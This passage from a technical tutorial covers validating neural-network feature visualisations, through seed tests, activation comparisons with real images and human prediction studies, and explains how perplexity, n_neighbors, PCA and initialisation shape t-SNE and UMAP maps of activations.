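The effect of the starting image varies by layer. Searches for class units and for units in convolutional layers mostly stayed close to their starting images. In the hidden layers fc6 and fc7, searches often reached the same image from completely different starts. Searches for one fc6 unit kept producing a turtle with goggles, even when they started from averages of human faces or cars. The unit's dataset examples also included sharks, bells and trucks. Starting from ten clusters may therefore reveal fewer than ten facets, possibly only one.

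The network's contribution is clearer when the result differs from the starting image. The "ostrich" unit turned an average of wild dogs, cows and giraffes into ostriches, which must have come from the network. The "bell pepper" unit started from an average of green peppers and produced green peppers, so some of the content may have survived from the photographs. One control is to start from the same average and maximise an unrelated unit, since whatever appears in both results probably comes from the starting image. To test the clustering, one can repeat steps 3 and 4 with other seeds, with k = 5 and k = 20, and with k-means applied directly to the 50 PCA numbers. A facet that appears in only one version may be a product of the clustering.

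The evidence for how often the method works is also limited. Nguyen and colleagues hand-picked the hidden-unit images to show varied facets, and *Feature Visualization* later described the approach's success as limited.

### Comparing variation within and between units

A seed test compares the differences between runs for one unit with the differences between units:

1. Choose several units from the same layer, including any that a reader might confuse with the target.
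2. Run the same number of seeds for each unit, with the same settings.
3. Measure the distance d between every pair of images.
4. Average d over pairs from the same unit to get W, and over pairs from different units to get B.
5. Compute the ratio W/B.

Suppose W = 0.30 and B = 0.60. The ratio W/B is then 0.5, so two images of the same unit differ half as much as images of two different units. A ratio near 0 means that the seed hardly matters. A ratio near 1 means that images of the same unit differ about as much as images of different units, so an image identifies its unit no better than an image of another unit would.

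The distance between images can be measured with DreamSim, a similarity measure tuned to human judgements, or as one minus the cosine similarity between activation vectors, preferably from an earlier layer or a second network. These vectors should exclude the target unit's activation, because the search raises it in every run. A plain pixel distance is unsuitable because it would treat the complex cell's shifted stripes as very different images.

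W alone can't show whether the images differ because of irrelevant detail or because the unit has several facets. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that all six distances between four runs for one unit are 0.30. For another unit, the four runs form two pairs, with a distance of 0.10 within each pair and 0.40 between images from different pairs. The average is (2 × 0.10 + 4 × 0.40)/6 = 0.30, so both units have the same W, but only the second shows signs of two facets. Publishing all the distances along with the ratio is therefore worthwhile.

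The ratio also doesn't measure how much the distances overlap. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) studied models of neurons in monkey and mouse brains. For each monkey neuron, they used DreamSim to compare the ten natural images that activated it most, both with one another and with random images. They summarised the comparison as d-prime, the difference between two means divided by a typical standard deviation. The same measure would suit a seed test. With the invented averages, d-prime is (0.60 − 0.30)/0.10 = 3 if the standard deviation is 0.10, but only 1 if it is 0.30.

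Using the same seeds for every unit can bias B downwards, because some pairs of images from different units then start from the same noise. *NeuroVolve* (2025), which generates images to produce chosen brain responses, checked for a similar problem. It kept the top 50 images from 1,000 seeds for each participant and brain region. Two random selections of 50 would share 2.5 seeds on average (50 × 50/1,000), and no region's overlap between participants was significantly higher than chance. Shared seeds were therefore unlikely to explain much of the similarity between participants' images. In a small seed test, it is simpler to leave same-seed pairs out of B.

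Bladon and Bent published one of the more complete recent comparisons, with five seeds for each of seven brain regions in their model. All five images for the face region contained facial features, in varying arrangements, and all five for a motion region contained streaks. Images for V1 and V2, the first two visual areas, were sometimes impossible to tell apart. Judged by eye, the ratio would be low for V1 against the face region but close to 1 for V1 against V2. A region that responds to scenes produced the most consistent images, but they showed only parallel lines, and Bladon and Bent were least confident about interpreting them. They didn't measure distances between the images, and they consider five seeds too few for formal statistics.

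### How many seeds, and which images to show

If a share p of runs reaches a facet, n independent seeds miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ:

| Seeds | Facet reached by 50% of runs | By 30% | By 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 17% | 59% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 3% | 35% |
| 30 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 4% |

Five seeds are enough to show that a unit's images vary a lot, but more often than not, none of them would reach the coarse peak of the two-wave unit. A sensible compromise is to use five seeds per unit when surveying many units and about 30 for a unit that a claim depends on. More seeds are less useful for the complex cell because most of its runs reach the same peak. A diversity term covers its range of images better.

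Showing only the best-looking run undoes the benefit of the extra seeds. If a run has a 10% chance of looking like a face by accident, the chance that at least one run will do so is 41% with five runs and 88% with 20. Bladon and Bent replaced one of the five face images in their main figure with the clearest face their method had ever produced. They disclose this in the caption, but the figure still shows clearer faces than five ordinary runs would. They also recommend choosing representative images by inspection, arguing that activation is a poor guide to clarity. That may be reasonable for an illustration, but it favours images that match what the researchers expected, so images chosen this way can't support a claim that the region responds to faces.

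Always showing the run with the highest activation is at least a rule researchers can set in advance, but it hides weaker facets. Showing every run is safest. If there isn't room, they can show the image with the smallest average distance to the others, or choose an image this way from each group and give the number of runs in the group.

### When the agreement comes from the method

Different seeds can also give similar images because the regulariser allows little variation. *Visualizing Transfer Learning* (2020) searched for images with a generator of human faces, which made a low W almost inevitable, and repeated runs gave similar faces. Only the generator's noise input changed between runs, so the paper warns that they give a limited view of the possible results.

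Comparing W with B catches some of these cases. If a prior makes every unit's image show much the same face, both averages shrink and the ratio stays high. The comparison fails when the prior differs from unit to unit. VITAL, for example, uses separate reference photographs for each unit, which could make the images consistent within units and different between them even if the network contributed little. Multifaceted visualisation has the same weakness if every run for a facet starts from the same average image.

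It therefore helps to vary more than the seed. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* searched for 20 varied images per neuron, normally starting from a mixture of noise and the neuron's best image. The researchers checked the method by repeating it from pure noise, with newly trained models, and with a single model instead of an average over four. For an image classifier, the equivalent is to repeat the seed test from pure noise and under a second kind of regulariser. If a feature appears in every run under one regulariser and in none under the other, agreement across seeds is not enough to attribute it to the unit.

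## Checking optimised images against real ones

An optimised image can mislead readers about what a unit detects even if it stays similar when the seed and regulariser change, because each run searches for the strongest activation that any allowed input can produce, and photographs may never come close to it. Suppose a unit reaches 10 on the furriest photograph in a dataset and 30 on a fine lattice that no photograph contains. Runs from all ten seeds could produce the lattice, and a reader would not learn that the unit detects fur in photographs. Geirhos and colleagues manipulated networks to create such a mismatch deliberately, and even training a network to resist adversarial examples did not prevent it.

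Running the optimisation with more seeds would not reveal either problem, so the evidence has to come from real images. Researchers can compare the activations that optimised and real images produce inside the network, or show people the optimised images and ask them to predict a unit's response to real ones.

### Comparing activations layer by layer

Geirhos and colleagues designed a check for units whose subject is already known. They used class units in the last layer of Inception-V1, another name for GoogLeNet, because training ties each of these units to one class. Photographs of cats share features such as paws, so they should activate partly the same neurons in earlier layers. If an optimised "cat" image represents how the network recognises cats, it should activate those neurons too. The check works as follows:

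1. Choose some classes at random and make several optimised images for each. Geirhos and colleagues used ten classes and ten images per class.
2. Collect real images of the same classes, leaving out any that the network misclassifies.
3. Record the activations of every layer for every image.
4. In each layer, compute the average correlation between the activations of two real images of the same class (S_same), two real images of different classes (S_diff), and an optimised and a real image of the same class (S_opt).
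5. Rescale the result: s = (S_opt − S_diff) / (S_same − S_diff).
6. Plot s against depth.

A value of 1 means that an optimised image resembles real images of its class as much as they resemble each other. A value of 0 means that it resembles them no more than real images of a different class do. If S_same is 0.40, S_diff is 0.30 and S_opt is 0.32, then s = 0.2.

Step 4 uses Spearman's correlation, which depends on the order of the activations but not their sizes. If a photograph produces activations of 9, 3, 1 and 0 in four neurons, and an optimised image produces 90, 8, 2 and 1 in the same neurons, the correlation is 1. Leaving out size is useful because optimised images usually produce much larger activations than photographs. Pearson correlation and cosine similarity led to the same conclusions.

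When the two baselines are close, small errors have a large effect on the rescaled score. If the baselines differ by only 0.01, an error of 0.005 in S_opt changes s by 0.5, so Geirhos and colleagues left out layers where the difference was below 0.01. They also had to sample the comparisons, because the network has 138 layers and sub-layers and they estimated that comparing all pairs of validation images from different classes would take about 1,800 years.

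In Inception-V1, s stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In many early and middle layers, photographs of cats were therefore no more similar to optimised images of cats than to photographs of pizza or aeroplanes. The later rise is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because the optimisation increases the class unit's activation and the last layers feed directly into that unit. Geirhos and colleagues also warn that different paths through the network can produce similar activations in a late layer.

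The similarity values might be low simply because optimised images look so unlike photographs. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues recomputed the baselines with images from ImageNet-V2, a newer collection with the same classes, and from NINCO, which contains no ImageNet classes. Same-class images from these datasets still resembled one another more than optimised images resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. They conclude that either strangeness plays no role or optimised images are much stranger to the network than NINCO images are.

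This argument overlooks that two photographs resemble each other partly because they are both photographs. Suppose that this general resemblance accounts for a correlation of 0.30 and that sharing a class adds 0.10. An optimised image might have only 0.20 of the general resemblance but the full 0.10 for its class. S_opt would then be 0.30 and s would be 0, even though the image contained everything specific to the class. Comparing optimised cats with photographs of *other* classes would test for this. A correlation of 0.20 would show that the class-specific part is intact, and 0.30 would show that it is missing. The NINCO baselines can't replace this comparison, because they compare NINCO images with one another. The published result therefore shows that the network processes optimised images very differently from photographs, but not how much class-specific content the optimised images lack.

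Layout may also contribute to the difference, because the check compares activations position by position. The largest layer has 802,816 values, one for every channel at every position. Photographs tend to have their subject near the centre, while optimised class images often contain several copies of the subject. Averaging each channel over its positions before step 4 would show how much of the difference comes from layout.

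An image that fails the check is poor evidence of how the network processes photographs of that class, although it remains an input that the unit responds to. Passing is necessary, but it does not guarantee that a reader will interpret the image correctly. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a dataset where all cows stand on grass. An optimised image of realistic cows on grass would pass, but a reader would mistake the unit for a cow detector. Scores for VITAL need particular care, because the method optimises images to match the activations of real ones in earlier layers and would probably score highly by construction.

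An inner unit has no class from which to take real images. The dataset examples that activate it most strongly can be used instead, with another unit's strongest examples as the different-class set, but any mistake in these examples will also affect the check.

### What a maximum leaves open

Geirhos and colleagues also asked whether a better search could guarantee a correct interpretation of a unit. They treat the unit as a function f that takes an image with pixel values between 0 and 1 and returns an activation between 0 and 1. A perfect search finds the lowest and highest activations and the images that produce them. The reader then has to predict f(x) for some other image x.

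For a simple case, let x be the contrast of a striped pattern, from 0 (absent) to 1 (full), and take two units:

f₁(x) = 0.2x + 1.6·max(0, x − 0.5)

f₂(x) = 1.8x − 1.6·max(0, x − 0.5)

| Contrast | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 1 |
| f₂ | 0 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1 |

Both units have a minimum of 0 without stripes and a maximum of 1 at full contrast, so a perfect search produces the same pictures for both. At half contrast, one unit's activation is close to 0 and the other's is close to 1. A reader can't tell from the pictures which to expect, and any prediction will be wrong by at least 0.4 for one of the units. If most photographs contain stripes at around half contrast, the pictures don't show how either unit responds to those photographs.

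The theorem extends this to any rule for making predictions from the pictures. In the worst case, no rule does better than always guessing halfway between the minimum and maximum, which is never wrong by more than half the range. The functions in the proof reach the minimum and maximum themselves at the midpoint input, which raises the unavoidable error from 0.4 to 0.5.

These functions are not exotic. Two ReLU neurons are enough to compute f₁ or f₂, so it doesn't help to know that the unit belongs to a neural network. Stronger assumptions help surprisingly little:

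| What the reader knows about f | Can the reader rely on predictions? |
|---|---|
| It is a neural network, it never falls as x rises, or it consists of straight pieces | No |
| It is convex (it curves only upwards) | No, but the proven minimum error is a quarter of the range instead of half |
| Its steepness has a known limit | Only on whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum, and only if the limit is small |
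| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | Not in general |
| It is a straight line in one input, or a constant | Yes |

A limit on f's slope helps by restricting its values between the two known points. If the slope in the stripes example can't exceed 1.2, the value at half contrast must lie between 0.4 and 0.6. With a limit of 1.8, it can lie between 0.1 and 0.9. Adversarial examples suggest that ordinary networks are far too steep for such a limit to help.

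Even if a neuron is known to compute a weighted sum, its optimised images may not determine its activation on other images, because different sums can have the same lowest and highest points. For two inputs between 0 and 1, x₁ and 1 − x₂ both reach their lowest value, 0, at (0, 1) and their highest, 1, at (1, 0). But at (1, 1) the first is 1 and the second is 0. Geirhos and colleagues note that a regulariser could remove this ambiguity. It does so for a first-layer neuron whose optimised image is its own filter, because the filter determines the neuron's activation on every other image.

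The theorem doesn't seem to rule out using optimised images to guide exploration, which doesn't require a guarantee. Geirhos and colleagues themselves recommend the images for exploratory but not confirmatory use. Their result concerns the worst case. For every unit that a reader interprets correctly, there is another *possible* unit with the same pictures that the reader would get wrong, but nobody knows how often training produces such units. The argument also applies to dataset examples, because two functions can agree on their ten strongest examples and differ everywhere else. Rejecting optimised images on this ground alone would therefore mean rejecting dataset examples too.

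The theorem does show that an investigation should not end with the optimised image. In the stripes example, one measurement at half contrast distinguishes the two units. For a real unit, one can fade the optimised image towards grey and record the activation at 25%, 50% and 75% of full contrast, then look for photographs that contain the pattern weakly. The photographs are better evidence because a faded image is still artificial.

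### Can people predict activations from the pictures?

In a laboratory study by Borowski and colleagues (2021), participants saw optimised or real images that activated a unit very strongly or very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activated it more. Optimised images helped them do better than chance, but real images helped significantly more. Experts did not do significantly better than lay people. One photograph in each pair had an extremely high activation and the other an extremely low one, so the task did not test the middle of the unit's range, and people could do well without being able to tell f₁ from f₂.

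Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel used the same kind of task in their 2023 study, *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. Geirhos and colleagues used that study's scores for 84 units to test their theory's prediction that simpler units should be easier to interpret. They started searches from the 20 photographs that activated each unit most strongly and measured the angle by which the gradient turned between steps. Units whose gradient turned less at the start tended to be easier for people to interpret (a correlation of −0.36 between angle and score). But a second measure, how far the whole search path strayed from a straight line, had almost no correlation with the scores (0.02). Geirhos and colleagues consider the evidence preliminary.

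*Feature Visualization* had claimed a particular advantage for optimised images, that they separate the causes of an activation from things that merely accompany them. If so, they should help people predict what happens when part of a photograph disappears. In 2021, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this on channels from nine layers of Inception-V1:

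1. The participant sees nine reference images for a channel.
2. Next to them are two copies of a photograph that strongly activates the channel. Each copy has a plain square of 90 × 90 pixels covering a different place.
3. In one copy the square lowers the activation as much as possible, and in the other it leaves the activation as high as possible.
4. The participant chooses the copy that activates the channel more.

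Fifty crowdworkers took part in each of five conditions and answered 18 main questions each. The two lead researchers also completed all the conditions as experts.

| Reference images | Crowdworkers correct | Experts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised images (2017 method) | 67% | 69% |
| Strongest photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Five photographs and four optimised images | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for one important patch | 66% | 70% |
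| None | 60% | 62% |

Chance is 50%, and the margins for the crowdworkers are 3 to 4 percentage points. People could evidently guess much from the photograph alone, perhaps by assuming that the main object matters. Reference images added about 7 points, and optimised ones had no advantage over photographs. However, the task may not be sensitive enough to distinguish the methods. The blurred photographs showed where an important patch was but didn't help more than the others, and even the experts mostly scored near 70%. Some questions may have been unanswerable with any reference images.

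Fel and colleagues adapted this task in 2023 to test MACO, which optimises only the phases of an image. They recruited 191 people online and excluded 17 who scored significantly below chance, leaving 174. Each participant saw images from the 2017 method, MACO images with the transparency map, MACO images without it, or no optimised images. The 57 questions covered 19 classes in each of three networks.

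They also moved one of the squares. In a pilot with 42 people, they had placed both squares as in the 2021 study. One often covered only background, and participants without reference images were right 83% of the time. In the main study, that square covered another object or a different part of the same object.

People shown images from the 2017 method were not significantly more or less likely to answer correctly than people shown no images. MACO images multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.0 with the transparency map and 2.5 without it, compared with no images. The factors were about 1.5 and 1.9, respectively, compared with the 2017 method. If people without images were right 60% of the time, multiplying their odds by 2.5 would raise that to 79%.

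The 2017 method may well have helped slightly, despite its null result. The other comparisons imply that it multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.3, which would raise 60% correct to 66%. On the logarithmic scale that Fel and colleagues used, this effect is about twice the standard error they report for the other comparisons. The ViT was the hardest network to predict, with the odds of a correct answer about 1.6 times higher for ResNet50.

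All the units in this study were class outputs, so a participant who recognises a crocodile in the optimised image only has to choose the photograph where the crocodile is easier to see. They don't need to know which parts of the crocodile the network uses. The study also had no group that saw real images as references, so it doesn't show whether MACO is more helpful than dataset examples.

In one of two user studies of VITAL published in 2025, Görgün and colleagues gave 58 people three tasks. In one task, participants rated how well class images matched the name of the class, and VITAL received far more high scores than the other methods. In another, they rated how well images of inner units matched real patches that strongly activated those units, and VITAL again beat MACO. This comparison is partly circular, because VITAL builds its images of inner units from such patches.

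In the last, harder task, participants described an image in their own words, and a text model measured how close each description was to the correct class name. Median similarity was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL than for the other methods. Since participants saw no label, this is good evidence that VITAL images are recognisable. But none of the three tasks required people to predict what a unit would do.

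The other study did, following the 2021 protocol. It tested 42 participants on four class units and nine inner units of ResNet50. It included DeepInversion, an older method that also uses statistics of real activations but produces only class images.

| Method | Class units, correct | Inner units, correct |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% | 95.24% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | – |
| MACO | 92.86% | 88.89% |
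| Fourier (2017 method) | 90.48% | 87.30% |

These differences are small in absolute terms. The percentages for class units are consistent with one answer per participant for each method, which would mean 42 correct answers each for VITAL and DeepInversion, 39 for MACO and 38 for the Fourier method. Görgün and colleagues report no condition without reference images. In MACO's pilot, people without reference images were right 83% of the time, so participants may have needed little help from any of the methods. Photographs have proved at least as helpful as images from the 2017 method, but neither this study nor MACO's had a group that saw only photographs, so that comparison is still missing for MACO and VITAL.

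### How dataset examples can mislead

Dataset examples make a good comparison, but they also have weaknesses. They pass the layer-by-layer check automatically because they are real images, and passing it doesn't show whether a reader will draw the right conclusion from them.

The photographs that activate a unit most strongly are also an extreme selection. Zimmermann and colleagues took theirs from about half of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, so they chose nine photographs from roughly 640,000. If a unit responds very strongly to a few dozen cats and moderately to thousands of cars, its nine strongest examples could all be cats. Dividing the range of activations into ten equal parts and showing five photographs from each would reveal the cars. The parts should cover equal ranges of activation rather than equal numbers of photographs, because most photographs may barely activate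 the unit.

A unit can seem to detect different things in different datasets. One that responds to black and white stripes will look like a zebra detector in animal photographs and a pedestrian crossing detector in street scenes. Bolukbasi and colleagues described this problem in 2021 for the language model BERT, where the sentences that most activated a neuron could suggest one simple theme in one dataset and a different one in another. Each interpretation looks convincing within its own dataset, so the examples should come from at least two collections with different origins. If zebras and crossings both activate the unit, stripes are a better hypothesis, which can be tested with a photograph of a zebra whose stripes have been painted over.

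Agreement between dataset examples and optimised images is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that an interpretation of the unit is correct. Both show what activates the unit most strongly, so both can miss the same weaker responses. Geirhos and colleagues cite work by Nanfack and colleagues, who changed which dataset examples activated a network's units most strongly without changing the optimised images.

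### Testing a claim about one unit

The human studies provide a design that also works on a small scale:

1. Write down what the optimised images suggest about the unit, including what should *not* activate it.
2. Collect real images from a dataset that did not supply the dataset examples, covering the whole range of activations.
3. Form pairs with different activations. Include pairs from the middle of the range as well as the extremes.
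4. Show one group of people the optimised images, another group the same number of dataset examples, and a third group nothing. Leave out anyone who helped to make the images.
5. Ask each person which image in each pair activates the unit more, and compare the groups' accuracy.
6. Cover or erase the suspected feature in several of the real images and measure the activation again.

The group without reference images is essential because people can score well above chance without any. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 68%, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 560 independent answers per group. Several answers from one person are not fully independent, so a study that collects them needs more. With 100 answers per group, only a difference of around 20 points could be detected reasonably reliably.

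If people do better with optimised images than with no images, but no better than with dataset examples, the optimised images contain correct information that photographs provide just as well. If people do worse with optimised images than with no images, the optimised images are misleading. This could happen with the unit that prefers a lattice, because people who had seen the lattice would choose photographs of fences over photographs of fur.

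## Setting up a t-SNE or UMAP map of activations

Researchers map a layer's activations to see how the whole layer arranges many inputs, rather than what one unit detects. PCA projects the activations onto a flat plane, so if they lie along a curved sheet, points from opposite ends can land on top of each other. t-SNE and UMAP instead place the points so that near neighbours tend to stay close together, and the result depends on their settings and on where the points start.

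### How t-SNE turns distances into probabilities

Some older methods tried to reproduce the distances between neighbours directly. This was largely unsuccessful, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding How Dimension Reduction Tools Work*, because distances in high-dimensional spaces tend to be almost equal. Small errors in them are then enough to change which points are neighbours. t-SNE, which van der Maaten and Hinton published in 2008, first converts distances into probabilities. If point i has the activation vector xᵢ, the probability that it "picks" point j as its neighbour is

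p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²), with the sum over all points k other than i

The scale σᵢ sets how quickly the probability falls with distance, and each point has its own. The user doesn't choose these scales but sets a single perplexity for all points:

perplexity = 2^H, where H = −Σ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i)

If a point picked each of k neighbours with equal probability, its perplexity would be exactly k. Suppose a point has only three neighbours, at distances of 1, 2 and 3:

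| Distance | Probability at σ = 1 | Probability at σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Perplexity | 1.72 | 2.95 |

With a small σ, the nearest neighbour gets most of the probability. With a large σ, all three neighbours get almost equal shares. The user sets the perplexity, and the program searches for the σ that produces it, raising σ when the perplexity is too low and lowering it when it is too high. For a perplexity of 2, σ would be about 1.16. If the distances were ten times larger, at 10, 20 and 30, σ would be about 11.6 and the probabilities would be the same, so the probabilities don't show how crowded a region is.

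Point i may pick j more readily than j picks i, so t-SNE averages the two directions:

pᵢⱼ = [p(j|i) + p(i|j)] / 2n

Here n is the number of points, and the pᵢⱼ add up to 1 over all pairs. For each point i, the pᵢⱼ add up to at least 1/(2n) over all j, so even an isolated photograph is attracted to other points in the map.

### How t-SNE places the points

The similarity of two points in the plane depends on their positions yᵢ and yⱼ:

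qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹, with the sum over all pairs of different points

This formula compensates for the plane having less room than the original space. In the 1,690 dimensions of Tiny VGG's last pooling layer, thousands of points can lie at distance 1 from a central point and at least that far from one another, but in the plane only six can. t-SNE's predecessor, SNE, used the same bell-shaped curve in the plane as for the data, and many points landed almost on top of each other. A bell curve with σ = 1 falls to 1% of its peak at a distance of 3.0, while the curve in qᵢⱼ has a heavier tail and falls to 1% only at 9.9. Moderately similar points can therefore sit much farther apart, which leaves room for the close ones.

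t-SNE then moves the points to reduce the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of similarities:

KL = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

A pair of neighbours placed too far apart, with p = 0.01 and q = 0.001, adds 0.023 to the sum. A pair of non-neighbours placed too close together, with p = 0.001 and q = 0.01, subtracts 0.002. The sum still penalises this second error indirectly, because the q's must add up to 1 and a higher q for one pair means lower q's for others, but it penalises separating neighbours more.

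At each step, point j pulls on point i with a force of 4(pᵢⱼ − qᵢⱼ)·d/(1 + d²), where d is their distance on the map. If q is larger than p, the force is negative and pushes them apart. Most programs save time by setting p to zero beyond the nearest 3 × perplexity neighbours, so with a perplexity of 30, each point attracts about 90 others. The repulsion also fades with distance. Wang and colleagues call t-SNE near-sighted because once two halves of a group have drifted apart on the map, hardly any force remains to reunite them.

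Early exaggeration reduces this risk. At the start of the run, the program multiplies every pᵢⱼ by a constant, commonly 12 for 250 steps, so that attraction dominates and related points gather before the map spreads out. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) report in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that Cai and Ma proved this phase is asymptotically equivalent to spectral clustering, which groups points by their links in a neighbour graph.

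### How UMAP builds and draws a neighbour graph

McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, derived their method from topology, but its steps make sense without the theory. It starts with a graph:

1. For each point i, find the k nearest neighbours. The setting n_neighbors is this k.
2. Find ρᵢ, the distance to the nearest of them.
3. Give each neighbour j, at distance dᵢⱼ, the weight w(i→j) = exp(−(dᵢⱼ − ρᵢ)/σᵢ), with σᵢ chosen so that the k weights add up to log₂ k.
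4. Combine the weights of the two directions, u and v, into one link weight, u + v − uv.

For the point with neighbours at distances of 1, 2 and 3, the weights must add up to log₂ 3 = 1.58. This gives σ = 1.13 and weights of 1, 0.41 and 0.17. The nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1, however far away it is, and step 4 keeps the link at 1 even if the neighbour's own list doesn't include the point. A link with a weight of 0.41 in one direction and 0.17 in the other gets a combined weight of 0.51.

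The layout usually begins with a spectral start. This gives every point two coordinates such that strongly linked points get similar values, and it takes them from eigenvectors of a matrix that describes the graph. The technique is also known as Laplacian eigenmaps. UMAP then goes through the links again and again, pulling linked points together. After each pull, it pushes the point away from a few others drawn at random, a shortcut called negative sampling, which *From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning* (2023) traces to earlier work. Similarity on the map is 1/(1 + a·d²ᵇ). With a = b = 1, the two forces are

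attraction = 2wd/(1 + d²) and repulsion ≈ 2/[d(1 + d²)]

where w is the link weight. For w = 1, both forces equal 1 at a distance of 1. At 0.1, repulsion is about 100 times stronger than attraction, and at 3, it has fallen to 0.07 while attraction is still 0.6. UMAP is therefore near-sighted too. In a map of handwritten digits that Wang and colleagues examined, most pairs of points were at least 3 units apart and exerted little force on each other.

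The setting min_dist determines the constants a and b. UMAP chooses them so that the similarity curve approximates one that stays at its maximum up to min_dist and falls off beyond it, so packing points closer than min_dist gains little. Raising min_dist from 0 to 1 raises b from 0.79 to 1.92. The setting changes how tightly UMAP draws the graph but not the graph itself.

### What a bad setting looks like

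| Setting | If too low | If too high |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (t-SNE) | Many small clumps and short strings, even within one class | Distinct groups run together |
| Early exaggeration (t-SNE) | One group appears as several separate pieces | If kept on to the end, tight blobs with wide gaps |
| n_neighbors (UMAP) | Fragments with no link between them | Small groups disappear into large ones |
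| min_dist (UMAP) | Points pile up and hide how many there are | Gaps close and groups look like one even sheet |

Most of these signs can also appear with good settings, since a class can really consist of small clumps. A pattern comes from a bad setting if it changes when the setting does. If n_neighbors is so low that the graph breaks into separate pieces, no attraction acts between them, and their relative positions come from the initial layout and the random repulsion. Counting these pieces takes one line of code and is worth doing before interpreting a gap in the map.

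Sources disagree on how far raising perplexity can shift a t-SNE map from fine detail towards the overall layout. *Preserving global structure*, a guide in the documentation of the t-SNE library openTSNE, describes perplexity as the trade-off between the two. It compares perplexities of 30 and 500 on a dataset of 44,808 cells. At 500, some cell types started to mix. This would be expected if a type has only a few hundred cells, because a point with 1,500 neighbours must take most of them from other types. Wang and colleagues found no setting that moves t-SNE smoothly from local to global structure. Their explanation is that even a long list of neighbours contains no information about how the points outside it relate to one another.

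In a set of 500 photographs split equally into ten classes, each photograph shares its class with 49 others. At a perplexity of 30, t-SNE uses 90 neighbours for each photograph, so at least 41 come from other classes, although the farthest ones carry little weight. At a perplexity of 10, it uses only 30, which could all come from the same class. Comparing these two settings is more useful here than trying a perplexity of 500, which isn't possible with 500 points.

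### Distance measure and PCA before the map

Both methods need a distance between activation vectors, normally Euclidean distance or cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between the vectors. The choice can change which vectors count as neighbours. For example, (1, 1) is closer to (1, 0) than to (10, 10) in Euclidean distance (1 versus 12.7), but closer to (10, 10) in cosine distance (0 versus 0.29).

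Cosine distance ignores vector length, which removes the effect of abnormally long vectors along with any information the length carried. The openTSNE guide recommends it because Euclidean distance breaks down in high dimensions, but that can't be the whole reason, because cosine distances also become nearly equal there. Once vectors are scaled to length 1, their squared Euclidean distance is exactly twice their cosine distance.

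Neither measure guarantees meaningful neighbours. In *Dimension Reduction with Locally Adjusted Graphs*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) drew the neighbour links on a map of handwritten digits and found many that joined widely separated clusters. Such links pull groups together, so a blurred border between two groups on a map is weak evidence that they overlap in activation space.

Many people first reduce the vectors with PCA, often to 50 numbers, as Nguyen and colleagues did before making their t-SNE map of photographs. This saves time and removes some noise, but it may also remove the differences between classes. Tjøstheim, Jullum and Løland (2021) point out in *Statistical Embedding* that the directions with the most variance aren't necessarily the ones that separate classes. Suppose that activations have a variance of 4 along each of 50 directions, and that two equally large groups sit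 at +1 and −1 along a 51st. Keeping 50 components retains 99.5% of the variance but loses the groups completely. A map of the full vectors would barely show them either, because their separation adds only 4 to an average squared distance of about 400. The next layer of the network could still use the 51st direction to separate the groups perfectly, so a map without visible groups doesn't show that the network fails to distinguish them.

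A simple way to test the effect of running PCA first is to compare each point's 15 nearest neighbours using 50 components, 100 components, and the full vectors. If the neighbours differ a lot, the map partly depends on the PCA step. There is little need for PCA with 500 photographs, since computing every distance takes seconds.

Running PCA before computing cosine distance changes the result, because PCA subtracts the average vector and angles are then measured around the average rather than around zero. The vectors (10, 11) and (11, 10) have a cosine similarity of 0.995, but subtracting their average makes them point in opposite directions, with a similarity of −1. To keep the original angles, one can scale every vector to length 1 before PCA and use Euclidean distance afterwards.

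### Where the points start

Becht and colleagues argued in 2019 that UMAP was better than t-SNE for single-cell data because it preserved the large-scale layout better and gave more consistent maps. Kobak and Linderman noticed in *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP* (2021) that the t-SNE programs in this comparison had started from random positions, while the UMAP program had started from a spectral layout. They repeated the comparison on the same three datasets, of 320,000 to 820,000 cells, running each method from both kinds of starting position.

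One score is the correlation between the distances separating points in the data and the distances separating them on the map. The other is the correlation between points' coordinates on a map of a subset of the data and their coordinates on the map of the full dataset.

| Method and start | Distances, three datasets | Coordinates, three datasets |
|---|---|---|
| UMAP, spectral | 0.70, 0.57, 0.30 | 0.94, 0.98, 0.49 |
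| UMAP, random | 0.41, 0.38, 0.14 | 0.24, 0.21, 0.22 |
| t-SNE, PCA | 0.59, 0.66, 0.28 | 0.95, 0.98, 0.92 |
| t-SNE, random | 0.32, 0.36, 0.18 | 0.29, 0.33, 0.06 |

t-SNE and UMAP both do badly from a random start and much better from an informed one. With an informed start, neither preserves distances better than the other on all three datasets. A simpler test, using 7,000 points on a slightly noisy circle, gave the same result. Both methods recovered the circle from an informed start, but from a random start t-SNE produced a knot and UMAP a tangled web with tears.

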